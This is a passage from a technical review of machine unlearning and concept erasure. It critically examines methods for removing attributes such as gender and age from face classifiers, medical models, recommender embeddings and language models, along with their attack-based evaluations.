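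Both methods end with fine-tuning to repair the retained labels. During this phase, each changed weight must stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its new value, to keep training from restoring the old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, accuracy on brown hair was 85% and the "forgetting" score for gender was 95%. Increasing $\varepsilon$ to 1.0 raised the accuracy to 90% but lowered the forgetting score to 70%. The paper doesn't define this score.

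### Results on faces

The main experiments removed gender from classifiers of ten facial attributes, using the face datasets CelebA and VggFace2. The table shows, in percentages, test accuracy on the retained attributes with ResNet-50, the larger of two networks, and the success rates of two attacks on CelebA.

| Method | Retained, CelebA | Retained, VggFace2 | Attribute inference | Membership inference |
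|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.74 | 96.45 | – | – |
| Retraining | 93.12 | 92.98 | 50.13 | 50.06 |
| CF-3 (retrains the last three layers) | 39.76 | 43.67 | 72.00 | 68.50 |
| SCRUB | 83.67 | 84.23 | 81.00 | 76.30 |
| UNSIR (adds damaging noise, then repairs the model) | 87.65 | 87.98 | 78.50 | 74.20 |
| SalUn | 88.23 | 88.67 | 84.00 | 79.10 |
| Weight filtering | 92.34 | 93.78 | 65.00 | 62.40 |
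| Weight pruning | 93.89 | 93.56 | 46.00 | 50.06 |

Weight pruning kept test accuracy above 93% on both datasets and with both networks, and it had the best retained accuracy of any method in three of the four tests. Some of the comparisons are hard to believe, because CF-3 scored about 40% on yes-or-no attributes, where random guessing would score 50%. Either something went wrong with that baseline or "accuracy" has an unusual meaning here.

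Hossain and colleagues also ran an experiment on Choi and Na's dataset of Korean faces. They report 96% accuracy for their original model, compared with 59.5% for Choi and Na's own age model. Hossain and colleagues used five age groups instead of eight, which would make the task easier, but probably not by that much.

The speed claims also need care. Weight pruning took 12 seconds on CelebA, a reported 27.45 times faster than retraining. The 35.5-fold speed-up comes from VggFace2, which has 3.31 million images. The paper describes training as fifty passes through 65% of those images, but its chart of running times ends at about 500 seconds. Finishing within that time would mean processing more than 200,000 images a second on one consumer graphics card. The timed runs probably used far less data.

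### What the 0.11% could mean

Hossain and colleagues report that they reduced prediction of the forgotten attribute to 0.11%. They call this "near zero" in one place and "near-random" in another, which are very different results for a yes-or-no attribute. They never define the figure, and it doesn't appear in any of their tables.

If 0.11% is the accuracy on gender, anyone could reverse the model's answers and be right 99.89% of the time. With equal numbers of men and women, those answers would contain about 0.99 of a possible one bit of information about gender. A model with no information about gender would score about 50%.

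The figure may instead be the share of photographs for which the model answers "yes", which fits the phrase "near zero" better. The model would then almost always answer "no", and its answers would reveal almost nothing, but it could still hold the information. Suppose the gym's model gives older members a score of 2 for "over fifty" and younger members a score of −1, and answers "yes" for any score above zero. If the developer subtracts 10 from $b_k$, the scores become −8 and −11, and the model answers "no" for everybody. Anyone who can see the scores can still separate the groups perfectly by moving the threshold to −9.5. Hiding the scores would still leave the backbone unchanged.

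The attacks look too weak to help settle the matter. The retained attributes include baldness and having no beard, both of which correlate with gender. An attacker should therefore do better than chance even against the retrained model, but the attribute attack succeeded only 50.13% of the time. The membership attack is even less informative. This request removes no photographs, so the retrained model has trained on all of them. If "membership" has its usual meaning, a score of 50.06% means the attack failed to detect photographs the model had used.

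Hossain and colleagues also claim "54-56% residual information", compared with more than 70% for older methods. They don't define this measure either, and no attack result in the table falls in that range. The 54% may come from the attribute attack on weight pruning, which was right 46% of the time. They present that 46% as better for privacy than random guessing, but an attacker could reverse every guess and be right 54% of the time.

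### Silencing an output and losing information

Better evidence comes from classifiers that assign each image to one category. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) notes that shifting the final layer's bias, as in the gym example, can suppress a category but leave its internal representation largely intact.

Gao and colleagues explain why this passes the usual tests. In a fully trained network, each category's features tend to cluster around their average, and the final layer's weights for that category point towards that average. They prove that, if this pattern holds exactly, changing only the final layer can make accuracy on one category negligible while preserving accuracy on the others. In Hossain and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, two baselines, SalUn and UNSIR, showed this effect by reducing accuracy on the forgotten category to 0% and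 0.48%, while linear probes still recognised 93% and 85% of its images, compared with 77% for the retrained model.

The proposed remedy sets each category's weights in the final layer equal to that category's average features. An unlearning method can then no longer turn the weights away from the features, so it has to change the features themselves. Probes recovered much less information from the resulting models.

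*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests unlearning by copying a category's features from the original model into a middle layer of the unlearned one. If accuracy returns, the paper concludes that unlearning had only suppressed the category. But this mainly shows that the later layers can still use those features, even though the earlier layers may no longer produce them.

Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, also found that a linear probe could still identify forgotten categories after retraining. On CIFAR-100 the probe was right 75.50% of the time, compared with 4.61% on a network with random weights, and it generally recovered more from more accurate models.

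To prevent this in a service that releases features, Cai and colleagues edit the features and leave the model alone. They move each feature of a forgotten category so that it resembles those of a randomly chosen remaining category. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the edited features assigned to one such target, $P$ the distribution of the target's real features, and $\pi$ the share of the forgotten category assigned to it. If the categories are equally common, the best possible classifier recognises these edited features with probability at most

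$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\pi-1-\ln\pi},$$

where KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. With 90 remaining categories and equal shares, a difference of 0.1 limits recognition to about 2.8%. Matching only the averages isn't enough, because the shapes of the distributions may still differ.

This approach doesn't transfer directly to multi-label models. A photograph tagged "over fifty" can't just be moved to another category, because its features must still support correct predictions for "squatting" and "using weights". If those labels correlate with age, the limits on hiding a correlated attribute apply.

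### Patients with several diagnoses

*REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning on a medical task with correlated labels. Two language models, BioLinkBERT and BioBERT, were trained to predict ten common diagnoses from hospital admission notes. A patient can have several of these diagnoses, and some, such as diabetes and coronary artery disease, often occur together. The unlearning requests remove patient records with all their labels. None removes a diagnosis from the model, so the benchmark doesn't test the kind of request the gym made.

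It has three levels of removal, from a training set of 30,257 records:

| Level | Records removed | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 64 to 512 | Random |
| Concurrent | 64 to 256 | Half resemble retained records, for example in demographics |
| Large-scale | 907 to 1,513 | 3% to 5% of the training set |

The next table gives BioLinkBERT's results after the removal of 128 concurrent records. The first three columns show macro-F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found for each diagnosis, then averages over the ten diagnoses. The last column shows a membership score, where 0 means the attacker can only guess and 1 means the attacker is always right.

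| Method | New records | Forgotten | Retained | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Retraining | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| The same, protecting important weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
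| Bad Teacher (copies a weak model on forgotten records) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent on 128 records, less than half a percent of the training set, almost destroyed the model's ability to predict any of the ten diagnoses. Training on retained records at the same time prevented this. With BioBERT, only SCRUB stayed close to retraining as removals grew to 5% of the data. With BioLinkBERT, Bad Teacher and gradient ascent with retained data also remained stable.

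Sharma and colleagues consider SCRUB the best compromise between accuracy and privacy. But SCRUB did slightly better than the original model on the records it was meant to forget, while the retrained model did worse, so there is little sign that SCRUB forgot them. The membership scores can't provide evidence of forgetting either, because the original model already scored 0.04.

They argue that gradient ascent disrupts correlations between diagnoses that still hold among the retained patients. This is plausible, since raising the loss on a record changes the features behind all ten answers. For one record with the usual loss, the gradient with respect to its representation is

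$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}(p_k-y_k)\,w_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the patient has diagnosis $k$ and 0 otherwise. A request to remove only diabetes would involve just one of these terms, but the change could still reach coronary disease if the two labels' weights overlap.

However, the experiments don't isolate that effect. They don't test uncorrelated labels for comparison, and an average over ten diagnoses can't show whether related ones deteriorated together. The selection rule may also have contributed to the collapse. If Sharma and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest macro-F1 on validation data, as the paper reports, the rule would have favoured broken models.

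### When the label and the concept differ

*REMEDI* groups detailed diagnosis codes into broader ones, so its "hypertension" label covers both malignant and benign forms. If a hospital wanted to remove only the malignant form, that form would have no output of its own to remove. A model retrained without the patients who have it would probably still predict "hypertension" for many of them, because it would have learned the label from benign cases.

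Zhu and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch in 2024, using classifiers that choose one category per image. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the developer always supplied images of automobiles to forget, but the request covered either automobiles alone or all vehicles, which here meant automobiles and trucks. The original model had either separate labels for automobiles and trucks or one shared label. The table shows percentage accuracy on everything the request covered.

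| What the model should forget | Labels in the model | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | Separate | 0.00 | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Automobiles | Shared | 87.76 | 94.67 | 5.76 |
| All vehicles | Separate | 0.00 | 50.43 | 40.82 |
| All vehicles | Shared | 0.00 | 96.79 | 8.69 |

When the request was narrower than the label, gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 5.76%, far below the retrained model's 87.76%.

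When the request was broader than the label, fine-tuning left accuracy at 50.43%, about what a model would score if it had forgotten every automobile and still recognised every truck. When automobiles and trucks shared a label, gradient ascent on automobiles also made the model worse at recognising trucks. This ruined the narrow request but made the broad one easier, because the broad request covered both.

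TARF, a method by Zhu and colleagues, begins with gradient ascent on the supplied examples and checks which other data the model gets worse at recognising. It treats the most affected classes as part of the concept to forget and trains the model on the rest. In one CIFAR-100 test, the model had a single label for all people, and the developer supplied only images of boys and girls. TARF reduced the model's accuracy on people to zero.

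When a model labels a concept's classes separately, TARF must be given the number of those classes in advance. It also assumes that classes with similar features belong to the same request, which may not be what the requester intended. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the model without a gender label still had a beard label. Whether that label should also be removed depends on whether the request covers only the gender prediction or anything that indicates gender.

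## Removing several hidden attributes at once

A recommender system can learn its users' gender and age from data that contains no labels for either, so there is no label to delete. Suppose a gym's app suggests classes and is trained only on attendance records. If women go to yoga more often and men to boxing, the app may come to represent men and women differently. The same can happen with age, so a member may want both attributes removed and still expect good suggestions.

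### How a recommender learns what nobody told it

Most recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts people's choices from those of others with similar histories. The app gives each member $u$ and each class $v$ a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the member's interest from the dot product $e_u\cdot e_v$. In a common training method that Chen and colleagues describe, the system compares a class $v$ that the member attended with a random class $v'$ that she did not. A training step then changes her embedding by

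$$\eta\,(1-p)\,(e_v-e_{v'}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct order. After many steps, the embeddings of people who choose yoga over boxing have moved towards yoga and away from boxing. The embedding summarises a member's attendance, so it can reveal whatever her attendance reveals.

Retraining on the same records would recreate the leak, so researchers test removal with the kind of attack that Chen and colleagues used. The attacker trains a classifier on the embeddings of users whose gender they know, then uses it to guess the gender of the rest.

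The attack tests only the embeddings. An app that still recommends yoga mostly to women may reveal gender through its recommendations, even if the attack fails to infer gender from the embeddings.

### Early methods for one attribute

The method that Guo and colleagues proposed for images in 2022 splits a network into an extractor, which produces an internal representation $h$, and a classifier. A small auxiliary network estimates how much information $h$ contains about the image $x$ and about an unwanted attribute $s$. The extractor then minimises

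$$-I(h,x)+\gamma\,I(h,s),$$

which rewards information about the image and penalises information about the attribute. The definition requires $s$ to be independent of the main task's label, so it leaves out correlated attributes, which are the hard case.

The computed version seems to contain a sign error. It includes the term $-\lambda_3I(h,z)$, where $z$ is the label of the attribute to remove and $\lambda_3$ cannot be negative. Minimising this term would reward the network for keeping the attribute.

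The results suggest that the code worked as intended. With the smallest network, an attacker's accuracy at recognising race fell from 31.1% to 13.5%, about the same as random guessing among the dataset's seven groups. Accuracy on gender, the main task, fell from 83.3% to 79.5%. Cutting the relevant areas out of the photographs hid race almost as well but reduced gender accuracy to 58.1%.

In the same year, *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) applied a different approach to a recommender called MultVAE. This model has an encoder, which compresses a user's history into a short vector, and a decoder, which predicts the user's choices from it. The method adds an adversary that tries to predict gender from the vector. The adversary learns to reduce its own error, while the encoder and decoder minimise

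$$L_{\text{rec}}-\lambda L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommendation error, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of removal. In practice, the adversary's gradient changes sign on its way back to the encoder, so one training step updates both sides.

Adversarial training requires the developer to train the recommender again. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, instead edited the finished embeddings. One version of their method pulls together every pair of users of different genders and penalises movement away from the original embeddings $\theta^*$:

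$$\sum_{i\in\text{women}}\ \sum_{j\in\text{men}}\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2+\alpha\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

The other replaces the sum over pairs with a distance between the two groups' whole distributions. The table shows results for one recommender on MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings. An attacker score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The last column shows how high the system ranks films that users chose.

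| Embeddings | Neural network attacker | Decision-tree attacker | Recommendation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.505 |
| Pairs pulled together | 0.500 | 0.985 | 0.443 |
| Distributions matched | 0.502 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Adversarial training | 0.513 | 0.611 | 0.488 |

Pulling pairs together made gender easier to recover, but a developer who had tested with only the neural network would have concluded that it worked perfectly. Li and colleagues found that the embeddings had collapsed into two very narrow groups, which the decision trees could tell apart but the neural network could not.

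The formula helps explain this. With $M$ men whose average embedding is $\bar\theta_M$, the minimum for a woman $i$ is

$$\theta_i=\frac{M\bar\theta_M+\alpha\theta_i^*}{M+\alpha}.$$

A user's original embedding is still there, but greatly shrunk. Decision trees compare each number with a threshold, so shrinking does not hinder them. The amount of shrinking also depends on the size of the other group. MovieLens 1M has 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so at the minimum the women's embeddings shrink about 2.5 times as much as the men's, and this difference in spread is a new clue to gender.

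Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*. After the pairwise method, decision trees scored at least 0.998 in five of six combinations of dataset and recommender. After distribution matching, attackers scored higher than in the 2023 paper in two of the six combinations. The neural network attacker scored 0.718 instead of 0.523 with the LightGCN recommender on MovieLens 1M, and 0.594 instead of 0.528 with the other recommender on a music-listening dataset. Some other scores were well below 0.5, including one of 0.360, which an attacker could turn into 0.640 by reversing the ranking.

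Chen and colleagues later extended distribution matching to attributes with more than two values. Comparing every pair of groups becomes slow, since 21 occupations make 210 pairs. They instead match each group to one common "anchor" distribution, which takes 21 comparisons.

### Removing gender and age together

In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) gave MultVAE one adversary for gender and another for age. Both take the same vector as input, and each has its own removal strength. The encoder receives the sum of their reversed gradients, so an update that hides gender could in principle expose age.

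They tried all 36 combinations of six strengths for each attribute, including zero. Afterwards they froze the recommender and trained new attackers on its vectors. The table gives results for MovieLens 1M, with the age error converted to years from the paper's 60-year scale. Gender accuracy gives men and women equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Gender accuracy (%) | Age error (years) | Recommendation quality (%) |
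|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 8.7 | 62.7 |
| Gender removed alone | 59.1 | 8.7 | 61.2 |
| Age removed alone | 69.3 | 10.3 | 62.5 |
| Both removed, best for gender | 57.1 | 10.1 | 61.2 |
| Both removed, best for age | 59.0 | 10.3 | 61.1 |

Escobedo and colleagues conclude that removing several attributes together can hide them more strongly than removing a single attribute, with a slight loss of recommendation quality. The quality score fell by less than 3% on MovieLens and by up to 3.3% on a music-listening dataset. On the music dataset, joint removal reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 67.0% to 52.8%, compared with 53.0% when only gender was removed.

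The evidence that joint removal is stronger is weak. The gender scores of 57.1% and 59.1% differ by two points, but each varied by more than five points across five splits of the data. The joint method also had more chances to score well, because 25 of the 36 combinations removed both attributes and only five removed gender alone. It is safer to conclude that one model can hide both attributes about as well as two separate models that each hide one.

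Gender and age also seem to have been easy to remove together. Removing either one barely changed how well the attacker could infer the other, so the experiment provides little evidence about attributes that the model stores in the same features.

On MovieLens, gender was hardest to recover with a medium removal strength of 400 for both attributes. Raising the gender strength to 600 or more made gender easier to recover. Escobedo and colleagues suspect this happened because the adversaries had begun to dominate the encoder's training.

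### LEGO: remove separately, then combine

Joint adversarial training has to start again whenever someone asks to remove another attribute. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by handling each attribute separately and combining the results.

The method starts with the original user embeddings $U_0$ and makes a copy for each attribute. For gender, it trains a small network $q$ to predict users' gender from their embeddings. It then estimates the information that the embeddings contain about gender from a batch of $B$ users:

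$$\hat I=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(a_i\mid u_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(a_j\mid u_i)\Big].$$

The first term measures how confidently $q$ predicts each user's own gender, $a_i$, from the embedding $u_i$. The second measures how confidently it predicts the genders of randomly chosen users from that same embedding. If the embeddings reveal nothing about gender, the two terms are equal and the estimate is zero. But the estimate is also zero if $q$ has learned nothing, whatever the embeddings contain, so it is reliable only if $q$ is well trained.

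LEGO changes the embeddings to lower this estimate, retrains $q$ on the changed embeddings, and repeats. If the embeddings move further than $\varepsilon$ from $U_0$, it pulls them back to that distance to protect the recommendations. The same procedure runs in parallel for age and occupation.

The result is a set of embeddings $U_1^*,\dots,U_k^*$, each with one attribute removed. LEGO combines them into

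$$U^*=\alpha_1U_1^*+\dots+\alpha_kU_k^*,$$

with positive weights that add up to 1, and adjusts only the weights to minimise the total estimated information about all the attributes. If another attribute is added later, the developer prepares one new copy and recomputes the weights.

There is an obvious difficulty with averaging. Suppose a member's embedding is $g+a+t$, where $g$ reflects gender, $a$ age and $t$ taste. Removing gender leaves $a+t$, and removing age leaves $g+t$. Their average is

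$$t+\tfrac12g+\tfrac12a,$$

so both attributes come back at half strength. With three attributes and equal weights, each would come back at two-thirds strength. Real embeddings are less tidy, and LEGO's changes to individual users may hide what remains, but nothing in the method rules this out.

LEGO's theorem doesn't rule it out either. Let $P_1$ be the total information left by LEGO and $P_2$ the least that a joint optimisation could leave under the same distance limit. Then

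$$|P_1-P_2|\le 2kL(C+2\varepsilon),$$

where $C$ limits the size of the original embeddings and $L$ limits how quickly the information can change as the embeddings change. Yu and colleagues say this guarantees that LEGO can protect all the attributes at once. It only compares LEGO with the joint optimum, which may itself leak. The bound is also loose. If $\varepsilon=0$, neither method can change anything and $P_1=P_2$, but the bound is still $2kLC$.

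In the LEGO paper's own estimates for LightGCN on MovieLens 1M, $P_1$ was 0.786 and $P_2$ was 0.754. LEGO came close to the joint optimum, but both values were far from zero.

### What LEGO's attackers recovered

Yu and colleagues used two MovieLens collections, with 943 and 6,040 users, and KuaiSAR, which has 25,473 users of a Chinese video app. The MovieLens attributes were gender, three age groups and 21 occupations. For each attribute, they trained a separate attacker, a neural network that predicts the attribute, on 80% of the users. The next table shows the attackers' average accuracy and the recommendation quality for three recommenders on MovieLens 1M when the task was to remove all three attributes. Both measures are percentages, and random guessing would give an average accuracy of 29.4%.

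| Method | Attack: NCF | Attack: LightGCN | Attack: MultVAE | Quality: NCF | Quality: LightGCN | Quality: MultVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Distribution matching, one attribute after another | 42.2 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Joint adversarial training | 44.3 | 39.7 | 26.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| LEGO | 41.6 | 39.0 | 39.6 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

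LEGO offers the best compromise here, since it kept nearly all of the recommendation quality, but attackers still kept between 51% and 56% of their original advantage over guessing. When only gender was removed, LEGO reduced their accuracy to close to 50%, the rate for guessing. The averaging example would lead us to expect weaker protection with more attributes, although the loss could have other causes. On the smaller MovieLens collection, LEGO brought attackers much closer to guessing for all three attributes. KuaiSAR is a weak test, because attackers barely beat guessing even on the original embeddings.

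LEGO did not perform best in every test. With NCF on MovieLens 1M, joint adversarial training removed gender and age more effectively, with an attack accuracy of 46.7% compared with 56.3% for LEGO, and its recommendation quality was slightly higher.

The adversarial baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. With it, MultVAE lost almost half of its recommendation quality on MovieLens 1M in these tests, but less than 3% in earlier tests by Escobedo and colleagues. The two papers measured quality differently, and Yu and colleagues used a fixed removal strength of 600.

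Choosing the weights helped. In NCF, the attackers' average F1 score, another measure of accuracy, was 41.0% with the weights that LEGO chose and 44.4% with equal weights. However, every attacker targeted one attribute at a time, so the tests would miss a combination such as "woman over 35" that remained visible after each attribute had been hidden on its own.

### Removing directions, and the order of removal

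Linear concept erasure makes it easier to see how one removal affects another. It aims for zero covariance between an attribute and every feature. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing about the attribute if and only if this condition holds. For an attribute with two values, zero covariance means that both groups have the same average features, so the developer only needs to remove one direction.

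Suppose the gym's app represents members by two uncorrelated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with equal spread. Gender varies with the direction $(1,0)$ and age with $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Removing gender turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(0,x_2)$. Now suppose the developer removes age using the direction measured at the start. The component of $(0,x_2)$ along $(0.6,\,0.8)$ is $0.8x_2$, and subtracting it leaves

$$(0,x_2)-0.8x_2\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(-0.48x_2,\ 0.36x_2).$$

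This is still $x_2$, shrunk and rotated, so an attacker can infer age exactly as well as before the second removal. Gender stays hidden because $x_2$ never varied with it. If the developer removes age first and then gender, gender leaks instead.

The order matters because the first removal changes the direction in which age varies. Once $x_1$ is gone, that direction is $(0,1)$. If the developer measures the direction again before the second removal, that removal works and the order no longer matters. In this example, the two removals then erase both features entirely, as removing both directions jointly would.

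Subtracting both original directions at the same time also fails to remove them jointly. The two directions overlap, so the method subtracts the shared part twice and would turn $(1,0)$ into $(-0.36,\,-0.48)$.

The example also shows how removing attributes can harm a feature that should stay. Suppose $x_2$ predicts whether a member likes evening classes. Removing gender doesn't affect this prediction. Removing age alone leaves the combination $-0.8x_1+0.6x_2$, whose correlation with $x_2$ is only 0.6. Removing both makes the prediction impossible. The order changes how much damage each step appears to do. Removing age appears to cause all the damage if gender is removed first, but only part of it if age is removed first.

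*LEACE* also gives the general method for linear erasure that changes the features as little as possible. Real features are correlated and have different spreads, so LEACE first rescales them with a matrix $W$ that makes them uncorrelated with equal spread. It then removes the directions that vary with the attribute and reverses the rescaling:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $P$ projects onto the directions to remove, and $W^+$ undoes $W$. To erase gender and age together, the developer includes both attributes' directions in $P$. Applying LEACE to one attribute and then refitting it for the other gives the same result in either order, as long as the developer knows the covariances exactly.

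The LEACE experiments also show why removing as little as possible matters. An older method, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the directions it uses. To remove parts of speech from the language model BERT, INLP took out 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and classifiers could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories. In a separate test on short biographies, LEACE removed gender from BERT's representation, while accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

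Erasing several attributes together can still remove many dimensions from an embedding. Gender, three age groups and 21 occupations can take up to $1+2+20=23$ directions. LEGO's experiments with NCF and LightGCN used 32-dimensional embeddings, so linear erasure could remove most of their dimensions. Hiding every combination of the three attributes could require removing even more, up to 125 directions, because there are 126 combinations.

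Directions also become outdated when a developer erases an attribute from every layer of a network, because editing one layer changes the features in the next. *LEACE* therefore fits the erasure for each layer in order, using the output of the layers already edited.

### Nonlinear attackers and multiple concepts

LEACE gives no protection against nonlinear attackers, such as the decision trees in the recommender tests. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls erasure against them largely an open problem and warns that nonlinear edits may damage unrelated information. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that no practical method can solve this problem in general without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, because in the worst case a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

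Newer methods are designed to defeat nonlinear attackers in practice. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, removes nonlinear dependence in many small steps, so a developer can watch how protection and usefulness change and decide when to stop. According to *MANCE* (2026), Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original, which would be a problem for a multi-task model whose heads expect a fixed size. MANCE is used on top of other erasure methods and keeps each edit close to the kinds of representation the model naturally produces, with the aim of sparing other information.

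*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a representation and then reconstructs it. The decoder, which does the reconstruction, receives the attribute separately, so the compressed version doesn't need to contain it. The method uses no labels for the tasks to be kept, which suits a developer who doesn't yet know what those tasks will be.

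Most work on removing several concepts at once concerns image generators, where the aim is to stop the model from drawing something. This is easier to check than whether a hidden attribute can still be recovered, but the same kinds of interference appear. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), the average success rate fell from 96.2% when five concepts were erased one at a time to 83.9% when they were erased together. Most of the decline came from nudity and churches, whose success rates were 65.0% and 67.0% when erased with the others. The other three concepts stayed at 89.5% or above.

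Researchers have tried several ways to limit this interference:

- *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) suggests making the concepts' directions perpendicular before subtracting them, which avoids the double subtraction in the two-feature example.
- *CASteer* (2025) uses perpendicular directions too, and erased pairs such as Snoopy and Mickey about as well as each character alone.
- *TRACE* (2025) gives each concept its own small add-on module, trains the modules jointly and penalises cases in which one removal brings another concept back. It reports high erasure rates for up to 50 concepts.

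*HOSE* (2026), which mainly tests single concepts, expects joint erasure to depend on how much the concepts overlap in meaning.

Overlap between the removed concepts and those that should stay matters just as much. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested Receler, an erasure method, on the concept "cat". A separate image classifier then recognised only 5% of the requested cats, as intended, but recognition also fell from 100% to 27% for tigers and from 94% to 12% for lynxes. It stayed at 100% for hot air balloons.

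### Removing both attributes or keeping one

In a small experiment with LightGCN on MovieLens 1M, Yu and colleagues compared removing two correlated attributes with removing only one. The table shows the attackers' accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 50% for gender and 4.8% for occupation.

| Attributes removed | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 11.4 |
| Gender | 51.2 | 9.4 |
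| Occupation | 70.7 | 4.7 |
| Both | 55.1 | 5.8 |

Removing gender cut the attacker's advantage on occupation by almost a third, but removing occupation hardly protected gender. Removing both attributes hid each one slightly less well than removing only that attribute, again as the averaging example would suggest.

This experiment left occupation in place, but recommendation was the only protected task, so the system did not have to keep predicting occupation accurately. A gym that wants to remove age but still predict accurately who lifts weights has a harder problem. Because age and weightlifting are correlated, a prediction that does not reveal age must lose at least a certain amount of accuracy.

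Guo and colleagues kept one labelled task, gender, when they removed race. But their dataset was balanced by race, and their definition assumes that the task and the unwanted attribute are independent. The chest X-rays of He and colleagues are a better test, because they wanted to hide chest tubes and still detect collapsed lungs, and the two usually occurred together.

He and colleagues also derive a prediction of where the damage should fall. Let $\beta$ be the difference in how often the two groups have the condition, which was about 0.77 for patients with and without a tube. Suppose a linear score is normally distributed and separates sick from healthy patients by $\Delta$ standard deviations in both groups. After LEACE removes the tube, the probability that a collapsed lung with a tube scores higher than a healthy lung without one becomes

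$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probability was 0.90 before, it falls to about 0.62. Such pairs make up 39% of all the comparisons between sick and healthy patients in this dataset, so the loss is large. The reverse comparison, between a collapsed lung without a tube and a healthy lung with one, becomes easier but is very rare.

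Keeping a correlated label also changes how a developer should interpret an attack's score. Someone who knows only whether each gym member lifts can already score 0.75 at separating the age groups, where 0.5 is guessing. A score above 0.75 from the embeddings would show that they reveal more about age than the lifting label does. Embeddings with a lower score could still contain information about age that the label doesn't, so the developer should also run the attack separately among lifters and among non-lifters.

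The recommender experiments tested removing several attributes, and the X-ray experiment tested removing one while keeping another that correlated with it. None removed two attributes while protecting a labelled task that correlated with both. Yu and colleagues removed attributes in only one order (gender, then age, then occupation), so their results cannot show how much the order mattered.

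## Removing one fact or ability from a language model

The recommender experiments at least began with a fixed list of attributes. A language model has no such list. It learns to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text by minimising

$$-\sum_{j}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),$$

where $x_j$ is the word at position $j$. A multi-task model's objective adds up errors over examples and tasks, but this one has no index for tasks. The same parameters learn to name capitals, translate recipes and find faults in computer code because the training data contain text of all these kinds.

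### A multi-task model without heads

Like the tasks in a multi-task model, a language model's abilities share parameters. But they also share the output layer, so a developer has no separate head to delete or hold fixed.

The grid of examples and tasks is harder to apply to a language model. Each of the gym's photographs had one label per task, but a sentence such as "Richard Perry, an airline pilot, is the father of Reid" teaches several facts at once, and other sentences may teach the same facts in different words. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) points out that a classifier has well-defined inputs and outputs, whereas many different questions can draw the same knowledge out of a language model.

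Requests are therefore less precise. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes requests to forget particular texts from requests to forget everything about an entity, such as a person, a book or an ability. To make a model forget a person, researchers usually gather or generate texts about that person and have the model unlearn them. They can rarely compare the result with a model retrained without that information, because retraining a large language model is generally infeasible and outsiders have no access to the training data. Qiu and colleagues instead set a looser goal, that the model no longer memorises the targeted content and retains all other content.

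A small experiment in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on a research forum, shows how hard it can be to preserve everything else. When a model unlearned the answer "Paris" to "The capital of France is", it also unlearned "Rome" for Italy, about 75% as strongly. A model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting a fact about France, what "capital" means, or that a noun often follows "is". The effect barely appeared in languages with other alphabets, so the model seemed mostly to lose its understanding of the English word "capital" in that context.

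### When the model can deduce a forgotten fact

Suppose unlearning removes from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but leaves the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who obtains those two facts can infer the removed one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls a fact "deeply" unlearned only if it no longer follows from the retained facts under a given set of rules.

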